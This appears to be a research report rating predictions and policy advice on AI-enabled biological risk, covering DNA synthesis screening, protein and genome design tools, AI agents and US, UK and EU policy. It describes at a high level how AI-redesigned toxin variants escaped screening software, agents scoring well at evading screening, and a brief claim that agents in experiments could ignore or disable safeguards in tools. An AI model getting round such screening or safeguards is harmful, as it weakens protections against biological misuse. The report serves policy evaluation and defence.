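Chatbots would therefore matter most for people with little training, and design tools for skilled groups and governments. Sandbrink's worst case was a pathogen that spreads more easily and kills more often than anything in nature. He thought terrorists were unlikely to use one, because few people want to cause such harm and designing the pathogen would take skill, time and money even with AI. He also worried about governments, because he thought some had held back from using biological weapons whose effects were hard to predict, and better design could remove that drawback.

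He also predicted that, in the near future, design tools would challenge controls that recognize dangerous DNA by its resemblance to known sequences. He described how the two kinds of AI might merge. Chatbots could give people plain-language access to design tools, direct laboratory robots, or eventually outperform the specialized tools at design.

The revised paper now online cites President Biden's October 2023 order, so some of this wording may have been written after June. But it still calls the risks "largely speculative" and treats controlled comparisons with the internet as future work. RAND and OpenAI published such comparisons in January 2024.

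The distinction between chatbots and design tools matters for scoring because a trial of chatbots does not test a warning about design tools. After the first chatbot trials found little, some organizations began asking which danger deserved priority. In *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024), Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues at Johns Hopkins and RAND urged governments to decide faster which risks needed the most attention and what would count as adequate testing. They defined their concern by the size of the possible harm rather than the type of AI.

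### The test of DNA screening

Microsoft tested Sandbrink's near-term prediction, apparently unintentionally. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, in the autumn of 2023 Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, wondered whether freely available AI tools could redesign known toxins so that DNA suppliers' screening software would miss them. In a study done entirely on computers, his team used AI to generate thousands of variants of ricin, a plant toxin, and worked with two large suppliers to see whether their systems would flag the sequences.

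Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds*, reports that the screening software missed as many as 100 percent of the ricin-like proteins. This was the worst result and applies only to ricin variants, so it is not the average failure rate of DNA screening.

Microsoft kept the finding confidential while it worked on a fix with suppliers, software makers and biosecurity organizations. According to Microsoft, the updated systems detected the redesigned sequences. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz writes that the team waited to publish until the fixes were "widely adopted". The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025. However, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites newer tests in which upgraded software caught "some" redesigned sequences, and advises continual updates as design tools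 improve.

A sequence that passes screening is dangerous only if the protein still works, and the *Science* study did not make any proteins to find out. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested this using harmless proteins in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. They found that a redesigned protein could have the right predicted shape and still not work. They concluded that the tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept its function and escaped detection, and that checking the results took considerable time and skill. In their preprint, they limit this conclusion to models in common use in early 2024.

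Horvitz and two other members of the Microsoft project helped write the follow-up, which makes it less independent. But they had little to gain from showing that the flaw they had discovered was less serious than it looked, so the result is fairly credible. Outside scientists had already raised the same point. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University called the risk serious but said that getting from a sequence to a useful quantity of working toxin was "far from" simple. Daniel McCluskey of the University of Hertfordshire thought people should be aware of the finding but not alarmed by it.

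The project is also a working example of managed access to evidence. An independent nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the sensitive data and code, and a committee decides which researchers may see them.

### Viruses written by AI

Redesigning one protein is much easier than designing an organism. In September 2025 researchers reported that Evo, an AI model trained on DNA, had generated complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. According to Teran, 16 of the 302 designs (5.3 percent) produced working viruses.

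Design on this scale still needs a laboratory. At a success rate of 5.3 percent, someone choosing designs at random would have to build and test about 55 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one that worked (0.947⁵⁵ ≈ 0.05). The researchers also had to give the model extra training on the type of virus they wanted and filter its output, so an amateur could not have got the same result by typing a request.

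Chan and colleagues report that the working viruses differed substantially from known ones, but they also cite a later analysis which found that Evo 2, the model's successor, produced working phages only within a narrow range around known sequences. Some experts Teran interviewed considered such models revolutionary, while others considered them underwhelming.

To spread among people and make them ill, the pathogen Sandbrink feared would need many properties that a phage grown in a dish of bacteria does not, and a designer would have to get them all right at once. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found that design tools of every kind still lacked fine control over several requirements at a time. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that no published study had used AI to design a new human pathogen and then shown in a laboratory that it worked. The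 phages show that AI design has advanced from single molecules to whole viruses, as Sandbrink thought it might, but they provide no evidence about how much worse than natural viruses a designed one could be.

### Who can get the tools

If design tools do become dangerous, it will matter who can download them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND's European branch examined this in their *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, published in September 2025. The index counted 1,107 tools from 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Of 57 leading tools studied more closely, 82.5 percent had at least one open component, which anyone could obtain. Among the tools rated potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open. Chan and colleagues summarize an analysis with the same central finding.

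The main result was that the researchers found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get. As Transformer concludes, the potentially dangerous tools are no harder to obtain than the harmless ones. Developers did not seem to be restricting tools according to risk. The index did not measure harm, so the result does not show that openness is harmless.

These findings rest on small samples. The 61.5 percent figure would fit 8 of 13 tools, and if so, reclassifying one tool would change it by several percentage points. With 57 tools, a correlation would have to reach about 0.26, where 1 is a perfect correlation, to be statistically significant by the usual test. The index could therefore have missed a modest tendency to restrict the riskier tools, though it would probably have detected a strong one.

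Some developers do take precautions. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect people out of its training data. When other researchers later gave the model some of the excluded data, it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* describes another precaution, a method for screening what users ask protein-design tools to do. Neither precaution does much to prevent misuse of older tools that people have already downloaded.

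### Agents that run the tools

Until recently, most people lacked the training to use biological design tools, even free ones. Agents might change that. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, quoted in Transformer, expects that within a few years people will ask an agent biological questions, and it will run a set of specialized tools and explain the results in ordinary language. If he is right, the two dangers Sandbrink separated would merge, because the people chatbots help could also use design tools.

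Teran considered the combination of language models and biological tools perhaps the most transformative trend in the field. She expected agents to get much better at processing biological data within 6 to 18 months, but thought agents that design proteins and organisms might take longer. She thought language models would probably be able to run biological workflows at least as well as human experts within two to five years. NTI's spring 2026 scan, the successor to Teran's, reported "steady, incremental progress" and said that coding agents had made computational biology easier to get into.

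SecureBio has a test in which an AI model designs DNA that must both assemble correctly and get past synthesis screening. Anthropic included it in its February 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Transformer, every model tested could meet one requirement or the other, but none could reliably meet both. Ikonomova and colleagues had found much the same for proteins. In each case, a score for evading screening alone would have made the AI look more dangerous than it was.

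Agents did better on ABC-Bench, a set of biology tasks made for them. Chan and colleagues report that every agent tested beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments, evading screening and programming laboratory robots. In three physical experiments, a robot following instructions written by an OpenAI model assembled the intended DNA. This is better evidence than a written answer. However, an agent can beat the median expert without succeeding reliably, and someone still had to own, stock and supervise the robot.

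In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), RAND tested whether agents could choose the right tool for a task and carry out basic operations with two of them, one that predicts how viruses escape immunity and one that designs proteins. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the agents could manage these first steps. RAND called the operations "toy tasks", so the result is an early sign that agents can start using biological tools, but not evidence that they can complete a project with them.

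The Frontier Model Forum brought such findings together in its July 2026 brief. The Forum argues that agents could lower the barriers to using design tools and also increase the maximum possible harm, and that testing a model and a tool separately may miss what they can do together. It also says safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents in experiments could ignore or disable them. The argument is sensible, but the brief contains no new data. It relies on other people's tests and on conversations with experts, including some at the companies that fund the Forum, and nearly every claim about harm uses "may" or "could".

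### Do agents erase the distinction?

Drew Endy considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, and MIT Technology Review reported in September 2026 that a fair number of scientists think existing safeguards are adequate. Others expect a sudden change. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, relays an AI safety expert's warning of "a 'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio", a reference to the Anthropic model that proved unexpectedly good at finding flaws in software.

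These views are partly compatible, because Endy was talking about the chatbots people use now, while Moulange and the Forum are talking about agents over the next few years. The only large laboratory trial so far found no significant benefit for novices, which fits Endy's view, though it used models from 2025. Tests on computers fit the other view better, because AI has helped novices far more with digital work, which is what agents do, than with physical work.

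The main disagreement is about what happens after the agent has finished. Even if an agent can choose a design tool, run it and explain the output to someone with no training, that person still has to judge whether the design is any good, obtain the material and get the design to work. An agent can test its own code in seconds, but most checking in biology happens in a laboratory, and the phage project needed hundreds of attempts for 16 successes. Cloud laboratories and robots could narrow this gap, but Teran reports that even advanced automated laboratories usually need a person to help.

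Most of the available evidence on people using AI agents for biology comes from trained users. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, an agent with which junior researchers planned and carried out successful gene-editing experiments, but those researchers already knew how to work in a laboratory. A direct test would give untrained people an agent with access to design tools, ask them to produce a harmless protein with a specified function, and compare them with people who had only a chatbot or only the internet. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that agents erase the distinction remains a reasonable expectation for computer work but a guess for laboratory work.

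### A test for moved goalposts

People whose prediction fails may claim they were really worried about something else. They may also change their emphasis for good reasons, such as a new technology or a new result. If anyone had named the later threat before researchers tested the earlier one, the later threat can't have been invented to explain the result.

| Year | Main subject of the warnings | Evidence at the time |
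|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Design software, for chemical weapons | One demonstration on a computer |
| 2023 | Chatbots, with design tools and agents as later dangers | Two exercises with no internet-only group |
| 2024 | AI in biology generally, and the largest possible harms | Chatbot trials that found little or no benefit |
| 2025 | Chatbots that outscore virologists, and design tools | Benchmarks, Microsoft's screening study and the phages |
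| 2026 | Agents that run design tools, and help for experts | Early tests of agents, but no bench trial |

Organizations turned to chatbots in 2023 more because a chatbot had become popular than because of any finding, since nobody had yet measured uplift. Their renewed attention to design tools in 2025 has better support, because Microsoft and the makers of the phages had shown something new. The support for turning to agents falls between the two.

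Here is how each change fares on the test:

| Change of emphasis | Later claim first made | Earlier claim first tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From chatbots to design tools | 2022 for chemicals, 2023 for biology | January 2024 | Passes |
| From chatbots to agents | 2023, by Sandbrink | January 2024 | Passes |
| From novices to skilled users | 2023, by Sandbrink | January 2024 on paper, February 2026 at the bench | Passes |
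| From the chatbots of 2025 to those of 2026 | 2023 in general terms, but with specific reasons only after the trial | February 2026 | Passes in part |
| Critics: from "nothing beyond the internet" to laboratory skill | By 2014 | January 2024 | Passes |

The fourth change is the most doubtful. People had said since 2023 that later models would be more dangerous, but only after seeing the disappointing result did Rodriguez and colleagues explain why the 2025 models had failed and why newer ones might not. Their explanation may well be correct, but it was fitted to a single known result and still needs to be tested in a new trial.

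This test is easy to pass in a field with many writers, since someone will have mentioned almost every threat. Sandbrink's paper shows that the field did not invent agents as an excuse, but an organization that had talked only about chatbots could still have used them as one. For a single organization, it helps to ask also whether it had made a claim that failed and whether it quietly dropped that claim. RAND had no failed claim to drop when it turned to agents, since the results of its 2024 trial were reassuring. SecureBio had warned about chatbots in 2023, but it kept testing that warning with its virology benchmark and the study of novices while it added tests of agents.

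An organization can also pass by always warning about the next technology. Each warning is then in time, but none reaches a point when it can be judged right or wrong. The best protection against this is to give a date or a measurable result, which Teran partly does and the Frontier Model Forum doesn't.

### Verdicts

The 2022 study qualifies because Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar, co-wrote it. Sandbrink's work qualifies because the organizations adopted its distinction, and the Forum's brief uses the same two categories. The protein follow-up qualifies because the chair of the DNA suppliers' screening consortium co-wrote it.

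| Claim | Rating | Confidence and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins (2022): drug-discovery AI can design chemical weapons, including new ones | Held up in part | Moderate. The software found known nerve agents, but nobody has made or tested the new molecules. |
| Sandbrink (2023): design tools will soon challenge screening based on similarity to known sequences | Held up | Moderate. Microsoft found that screening missed redesigned toxins, though the proteins may not have worked and suppliers have since updated their software. |
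| Sandbrink (2023): design tools may enable pathogens far worse than any in nature | Cannot be tested | High. "May" has no deadline, and no published study has produced an AI-designed human pathogen. |
| Ikonomova and colleagues (2025): design tools cannot yet reliably keep a protein's function and escape screening | Held up | Moderate, and only for the tools of early 2024. The evidence comes from harmless proteins and a team that overlaps with Microsoft's. |
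| Teran (2026): agents will work much better with biological tools within 6 to 18 months | Not yet due | Moderate. The period runs into 2027, and early tests point the right way. |
| Teran (2026): language models will run biological workflows at least as well as experts within two to five years | Not yet due | High. The earliest date is about the end of 2027. |
| Frontier Model Forum (2026): agents with biological tools may lower barriers and raise the ceiling of harm | Cannot be tested | High. The claim gives no date, amount or group of users. |

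## Advice taken and reversed in the United States

We score recommendations against orders, laws and budgets instead of trials and tests. These records are easier to find, but a new president can revoke an order in a day. The organizations have most often recommended requiring synthesis screening. Between 2023 and 2026 the US government ordered screening, published rules for it, set them aside and then issued stricter ones.

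### Four steps for scoring a recommendation

The scorer first finds a dated text and copies out who is supposed to do what. "Require screening" can mean at least two things. A government can tell the researchers it funds to buy only from suppliers that screen, or it can tell every supplier to screen every order. The United States has chosen only the first, so the scorer cannot rate an organization that says only that it "supports screening".

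President Biden's order on AI matched earlier advice on screening DNA orders, but that doesn't show that any one paper led to the order. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a policy paper from a consortium of synthetic biologists, appeared 18 months before the order, when screening was already an old idea. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the idea to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that others could misuse the technology. Suppliers had their own screening rules before the health department issued guidance in 2010, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

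The scorer then asks whether officials credit the advice. A statement by the official who acted is the best evidence, and an adviser's account is weaker. For example, the RAND commentary on Casagrande's White House briefing cites President Trump's AI Action Plan as a sign that policymakers had "taken note" of the danger. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026), an article for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the main screening bill as inspired in part by the US biotechnology commission. Both accounts may be right, but neither comes from the people who wrote the plan or the bill. Credit matters mainly to a funder who wants to know whether the advice made any difference.

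Last, the scorer checks whether the act is in force and whether anyone enforces it. A signed policy may start a year later, lack a budget or carry no penalty.

### From an AI order to a screening policy

Biden's Executive Order 14110, a general order on AI signed in October 2023, told agencies to make screening a condition of funding for life-science research. The White House said this would create "powerful incentives" to screen and help manage risks "potentially made worse by AI", according to Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI*. Officials had adopted the organizations' reasoning, though this is weaker evidence of influence than naming them would have been.

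The White House science office published the rules on April 29, 2024, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from suppliers that followed the framework. A forum summary, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, lists the suppliers' duties, including checking customers and sequences, reporting suspicious orders to the FBI and keeping records. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance and, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, could choose their own screening software.

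*Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave April 26, 2025 as the probable date when buyers would have to start checking their suppliers. By then Trump had taken office and revoked Biden's order, though the framework remained in place, at least on paper. On May 5, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which directed officials to revise or replace the framework by early August. They missed the deadline. In February 2026 Transformer reported that screening "isn't required for anyone at all".

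Some people still expected the framework's second stage to take effect. It would reduce the minimum length of the sequences that suppliers had to check from 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, to 50. Rutgers University told its researchers that this would happen on October 13, 2026. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) still treated it as a real deadline in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, and complained that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised. Most likely, the framework formally remained in place while agencies waited for its replacement, so careful suppliers kept following rules that nobody enforced. A scorer who checked only whether a framework existed would have missed the reversal.

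The Trump administration never argued against screening itself. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it proposed that every institution with federal research funding use suppliers that screen, and that the government enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' word. It finally issued a replacement on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the terms, which are stricter than those of 2024:

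| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Buyers with federal life-science funding | The same buyers, including those funded through another grantee |
| How suppliers qualify | They attest to their own compliance | They obtain certification and use screening software that a federal agency has verified |
| Shortest sequence checked | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
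| Benchtop machines | Rules cover their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that verified software has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Full effect | Buyers' duties due to start in April 2025 | October 2027 |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test suppliers by posing as an attacker. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution.

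Biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified praise. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA"; 王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes Drew Endy as calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt said it would make DNA harder to misuse.

The policy change delayed a binding rule for federally funded buyers by as much as two and a half years, from April 2025 to October 2027, but the new rule is stronger than the old one. In February 2026 a scorer would have rated the advice to screen federally funded purchases "adopted then reversed". "Adopted in part" now fits better, because a replacement has been issued but is not fully in force. The rating should become "adopted" in October 2027 if NIST and the funding agencies keep to the schedule.

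### The bill and the open letter

Another president could withdraw the new policy as easily as Trump replaced the old one. In July 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI policy, therefore urged Congress to put screening into law and prevent "policy whiplash between administrations" (*Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*). The Trump administration had already begun to change the policy by then.

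Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, proposed such a law, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. Cotton introduced it on January 29, 2026, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The bill would have the Commerce Department write screening rules for suppliers instead of regulating them through conditions on their customers' grants. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* lists provisions for audits and for fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organizations. The White House would also have 90 days to assess the wider system of biosecurity oversight.

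The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) welcomed the bill, and NTI endorsed it. The bill competes with a separate bipartisan bill that would give NIST a role in setting standards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion piece in favor of screening every order.

Support for mandatory screening widened in June. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that researchers, technologists, security experts and former White House officials published a letter calling for it on June 3. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from a think tank that helped organize the letter, says the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. They asked Congress to act in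 its current session, set one national standard and require suppliers to keep records. They argued that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know investigators can trace an order.

The letter is good evidence that the industry accepts regulation, but many of the signatories had something to gain. The rules would apply to DNA suppliers and not to AI companies' models. They would also keep suppliers that already screen from losing business to rivals that don't, a problem the White House acknowledges in the preamble to its own policy. These interests don't make the proposal a bad one, but the number of prominent signatures is weak evidence of how well screening works.

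In the latest account of their status, dated November 12, 2026, NTI listed the Senate bill, S. 3741, and a House bill, H.R. 10197, as pending. It called for Congress to combine them and pass the result early in its next two-year term. Any bill still pending when that term begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The advice to require screening by law therefore rates "not adopted". In the survey, experts expected safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening to cut the risk by about two-thirds, but they were asked to assume a law, and the United States has only a condition on grants.

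### Reporting, testing and the commission's report

Biden's order also required companies to tell the government about AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because a design tool can be much smaller than a chatbot and still raise concern. This rule ended with the order in January 2025. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a later policy that mentions AI, but it governs federally funded research, so it's a poor substitute for a reporting duty on developers, many of whom don't depend on federal grants.

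The reporting rule is rated "adopted then reversed", although its origins are less clear than those of screening. A scorer who can date the government's action but not the advice should treat the rating only as a record of what happened to the rule, and should not credit any organization for it.

Government testing of AI models met fewer setbacks. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute under Biden, and in 2024 the institute agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and, in the AI Action Plan, gave it the job of evaluating leading models for national security risks, including biological ones.

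The program's weakness is that developers take part voluntarily, so a company with something to hide could decline. Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls to replace voluntary consultations with government review, and suggest that CAISI could run it. Because a voluntary program can provide only some of the review that Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins has called for, this report rates his advice "adopted in part".

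In January 2024 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that chatbots did not significantly raise the risk of a biological weapon. Its main report to Congress, in April 2025, covered American competitiveness as well as security and recommended, among other things, reforming the oversight of biosafety and biosecurity. The commission's interest in oversight therefore didn't depend on alarm about chatbots. Cotton and Klobuchar's bill would begin the reform it recommended.

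Agencies have moved further than Congress. In July 2026 the government replaced its 2024 policy on risky biological research. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the new policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" work, such as experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, though some projects may qualify for funding after stricter review. Oversight now depends on an experiment's possible results, rather than mainly on a list of pathogens. The reform is substantial, but there is little basis for crediting the commission, because the new policy followed from Trump's May 2025 order.

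Introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort, and bills are an especially weak sign of the commission's influence because some of its members sit in Congress and can introduce bills based on their own advice. National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the commission announced two bills in September 2026 to protect biological data and facilities. The commission's chair, Senator Todd Young, introduced them in the Senate with a colleague, and two other commissioners helped introduce them in the House.

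The BIOSECURE Act became law in December 2025. It restricts federal agencies and recipients of federal money from using equipment and services from certain biotechnology companies (K&L Gates, *BIOSECURE Act*, 2026). This fits the commission's concern with foreign competition, but Congress was already debating versions of the Act before the commission reported. The Act also concerns whom the government does business with and does little to stop someone from making a pathogen.

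### Why the rules changed

The screening rules were reversed mostly because the president changed, and disagreement over screening had very little to do with it. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the advice failed to persuade. Trump revoked an AI order that happened to contain the screening clause, left the framework in place for more than three months, and then asked for a better version. Transformer reports that the May 2025 order was meant to extend screening to researchers without federal funding, which Biden had not done. The final policy doesn't do so either, but it is still tougher than the one it replaced.

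Disagreement had more to do with the end of the reporting rule. In the AI Action Plan, the administration described Biden's order as the forerunner of an "onerous" system of regulation, by which it meant rules such as requiring developers to report their models. It hasn't restored that requirement in nearly two years.

Limited agency capacity probably caused some of the delay. The replacement was 15 months late, the guidance for October 2026 did not arrive on time, and the new policy on risky research took until July 2026. The administration had meanwhile laid off nearly 25 percent of the health department's staff, according to Transformer. But the White House science office was responsible for the screening framework, and no official has publicly blamed a lack of staff for its delay. The final policy is much more detailed than a simple revision needed to be, so officials may also have spent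 the time arguing about its contents.

Industry opposition is the weakest explanation. Large suppliers had screened voluntarily for years, and major American ones have endorsed a law that covers the whole market. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins center counts industry support among the reasons for the policy's momentum and names gridlock in Congress as an obstacle (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026). She also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the rules that govern them. Because large suppliers are so keen on regulation, capture is a more realistic worry than their opposition.

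### The case against mandatory screening

The oldest objection is that regulation is slow and hard to change. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* argued, well before the present debate, for voluntary guidelines that governments would encourage but not impose. The objection has proved partly right, since the United States took three years to get from Biden's order to a policy with penalties. But voluntary rules left honest suppliers competing with careless ones, and supporters of those rules never found a good answer to that problem. A law could let agencies update the technical standards without a new vote, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed.

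Cost is also a fair concern, and much of it will fall on universities. 王 reports that Esvelt expects the policy to add greatly to the workload of their biosafety staff. NIST has little time to write standards, verify software and test suppliers, and Endy pointed out that its funding is uncertain. According to NTI, the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". If the money doesn't come, universities could face penalties before the approved suppliers and software are ready.

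Several supporters of screening also stress its limits. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy applies only in the United States, that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it, and that the rules don't cover machines already in laboratories. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back old machines but don't have to. Esvelt doubts the minimum length is low enough. Microsoft's study had already shown that screening software needs regular repair as design tools improve.

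In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write for Sentinel Bio, a funder of this work, that screening whole genes is no longer enough by itself because laboratory methods and AI agents have both advanced. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also admit that screening may become less robust than they had hoped, and that they might then give it lower priority. Because Sentinel Bio has said in advance what would change its mind, it is easier to hold to account than an organization that only calls for more screening. These doubts are a stronger reason to improve the checks and add others, such as monitoring of contract laboratories, than to leave most private buyers outside the rules, since a check that stops some attackers is still useful if it places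 little burden on honest customers.

In a hostile blog post, *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, Fleetwood (2026) objects that the Senate bill would give the government power over the sequences needed to make vaccines as well as pathogens. Officials would indeed decide which sequences count as dangerous, and a long or careless list could hold up legitimate work in an emergency. But screening checks who is buying and why, and lets scientists with a good reason go ahead. The concern about research freedom applies better to the July 2026 policy on risky research, which makes universities review all their life-science projects and bars government funding for some kinds of work. Someone could sensibly oppose that policy and still favor screening.

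Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks. Officials could pursue both, but with limited time and money they may end up choosing between them.

### Verdicts

The reporting rule is listed without a source because its origin is unclear. Americans for Responsible Innovation works on general AI policy, but its advice is included because it deals specifically with screening.

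| Recommendation | Source | Act | Status | Rating and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require screening for purchases by federally funded institutions | Americans for Responsible Innovation, July 2025 | 2026 screening policy, replacing the 2024 framework | Issued in November 2026, with full effect due in October 2027 | Adopted in part. High: the policy has penalties but is not yet fully in force. |
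| Require every supplier to screen, by law | NTI, 2026, and the June 2026 open letter | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Both pending on November 12, 2026 | Not adopted. High |
| Require developers to report models trained on biological sequence data | Unclear | Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Adopted then reversed. Moderate: the rule's history is clear, but not who proposed it. |
| Have the government review the most powerful models for national security risks | Inglesby of Johns Hopkins, 2026 | Testing by the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Active but voluntary | Adopted in part. Moderate |
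| Reform oversight of biosafety and biosecurity | US biotechnology commission, April 2025 | July 2026 policy on risky research, and S. 3741 | Policy issued, bill pending | Adopted in part. Low: the policy came from a separate order and covers only some of the problem. |

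## Advice taken up in the United Kingdom and the European Union

The British government tests AI models and has published guidance on selling synthetic DNA, but neither has the force of law. The European Union already regulates the developers of the most powerful models, but its rules on DNA screening are still a proposal. The ratings are the same as for American policy.

### The strategy of 2023

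The *UK Biological Security Strategy*, published in June 2023, is Britain's main policy on biological threats. In it, the government promised regular exercises, a "Biothreats Radar" to monitor emerging threats, and a minister for biological security who would report to Parliament. It also promised to prevent the misuse of engineering biology.

The UK government has kept most of these promises. According to its July 2026 progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy*, 14 departments and agencies use the radar, and officials relied on it during that year's hantavirus outbreak. King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* called investment the real test of the strategy. The government has since announced £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres, more than half of it for the animal health laboratories at Weybridge.

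None of this shows that AI-biosecurity organizations influenced the strategy. It updated a 2018 strategy, and ministers have linked it to the lessons of COVID-19, which would have been reason enough to write it. The promises are also the government's own, and we can't rate them as recommendations without advice of a known date to compare them with.

### A summit and a testing institute

In November 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the attending governments named biotechnology among the areas where AI worried them most. He also announced the institute that is now the AI Security Institute. It tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta but has no power to approve or ban them, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. By July 2025 Britain had a permanent team assessing how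 AI could assist chemical and biological misuse, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025).

Many people were calling for government testing of AI in 2023. Sunak's government announced the taskforce that grew into the UK AI Safety Institute that April, three months before Dario Amodei recommended a testing and auditing regime to the US Senate, so his testimony can't have been the source of the idea. Even advice that came before a policy may have had no effect on it.

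The testing has remained voluntary. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but two years later the government had not introduced a frontier AI bill. In July 2026 it said only that it would "scope options to legislate" on several biological risks, including those from AI, when Parliament had time.

### What the institute found in biology

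In December 2025, AISI published its first broad account of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems. On a private set of over 280 open-ended biology questions, models first outscored specialists in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored up to 60 percent higher. The specialists averaged 38 percent, so a score 60 percent higher would be about 61 percent. AISI describes the specialists as PhD-level, but it also accepted people with equivalent experience, such as four years in biosecurity policy, so some may have known little about laboratory work.

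AISI also asked models to write laboratory protocols. An AI judge scored each protocol out of ten, with a score below five meaning that at least one essential component was missing. Models began producing workable protocols in late 2024. The institute had some of these tested in a real laboratory, so this result is better supported than a score for written answers alone. The best models beat human experts at troubleshooting by up to 90 percent.

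The most useful result comes from a study in which non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus, some with AI and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI does not give the success rate without AI. If it was 5 percent, the rate with AI would be about 20 percent, and if it was 30 percent, the rate with AI would be 67 percent. Either gain would be large, as it was in SecureBio and Scale AI's study of novices.

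AISI also found that models struggled to design a whole plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, although they could locate the DNA sequences needed for it. They might, for instance, join the pieces in the wrong order. AISI still thought AI could shorten the design process from weeks to days.

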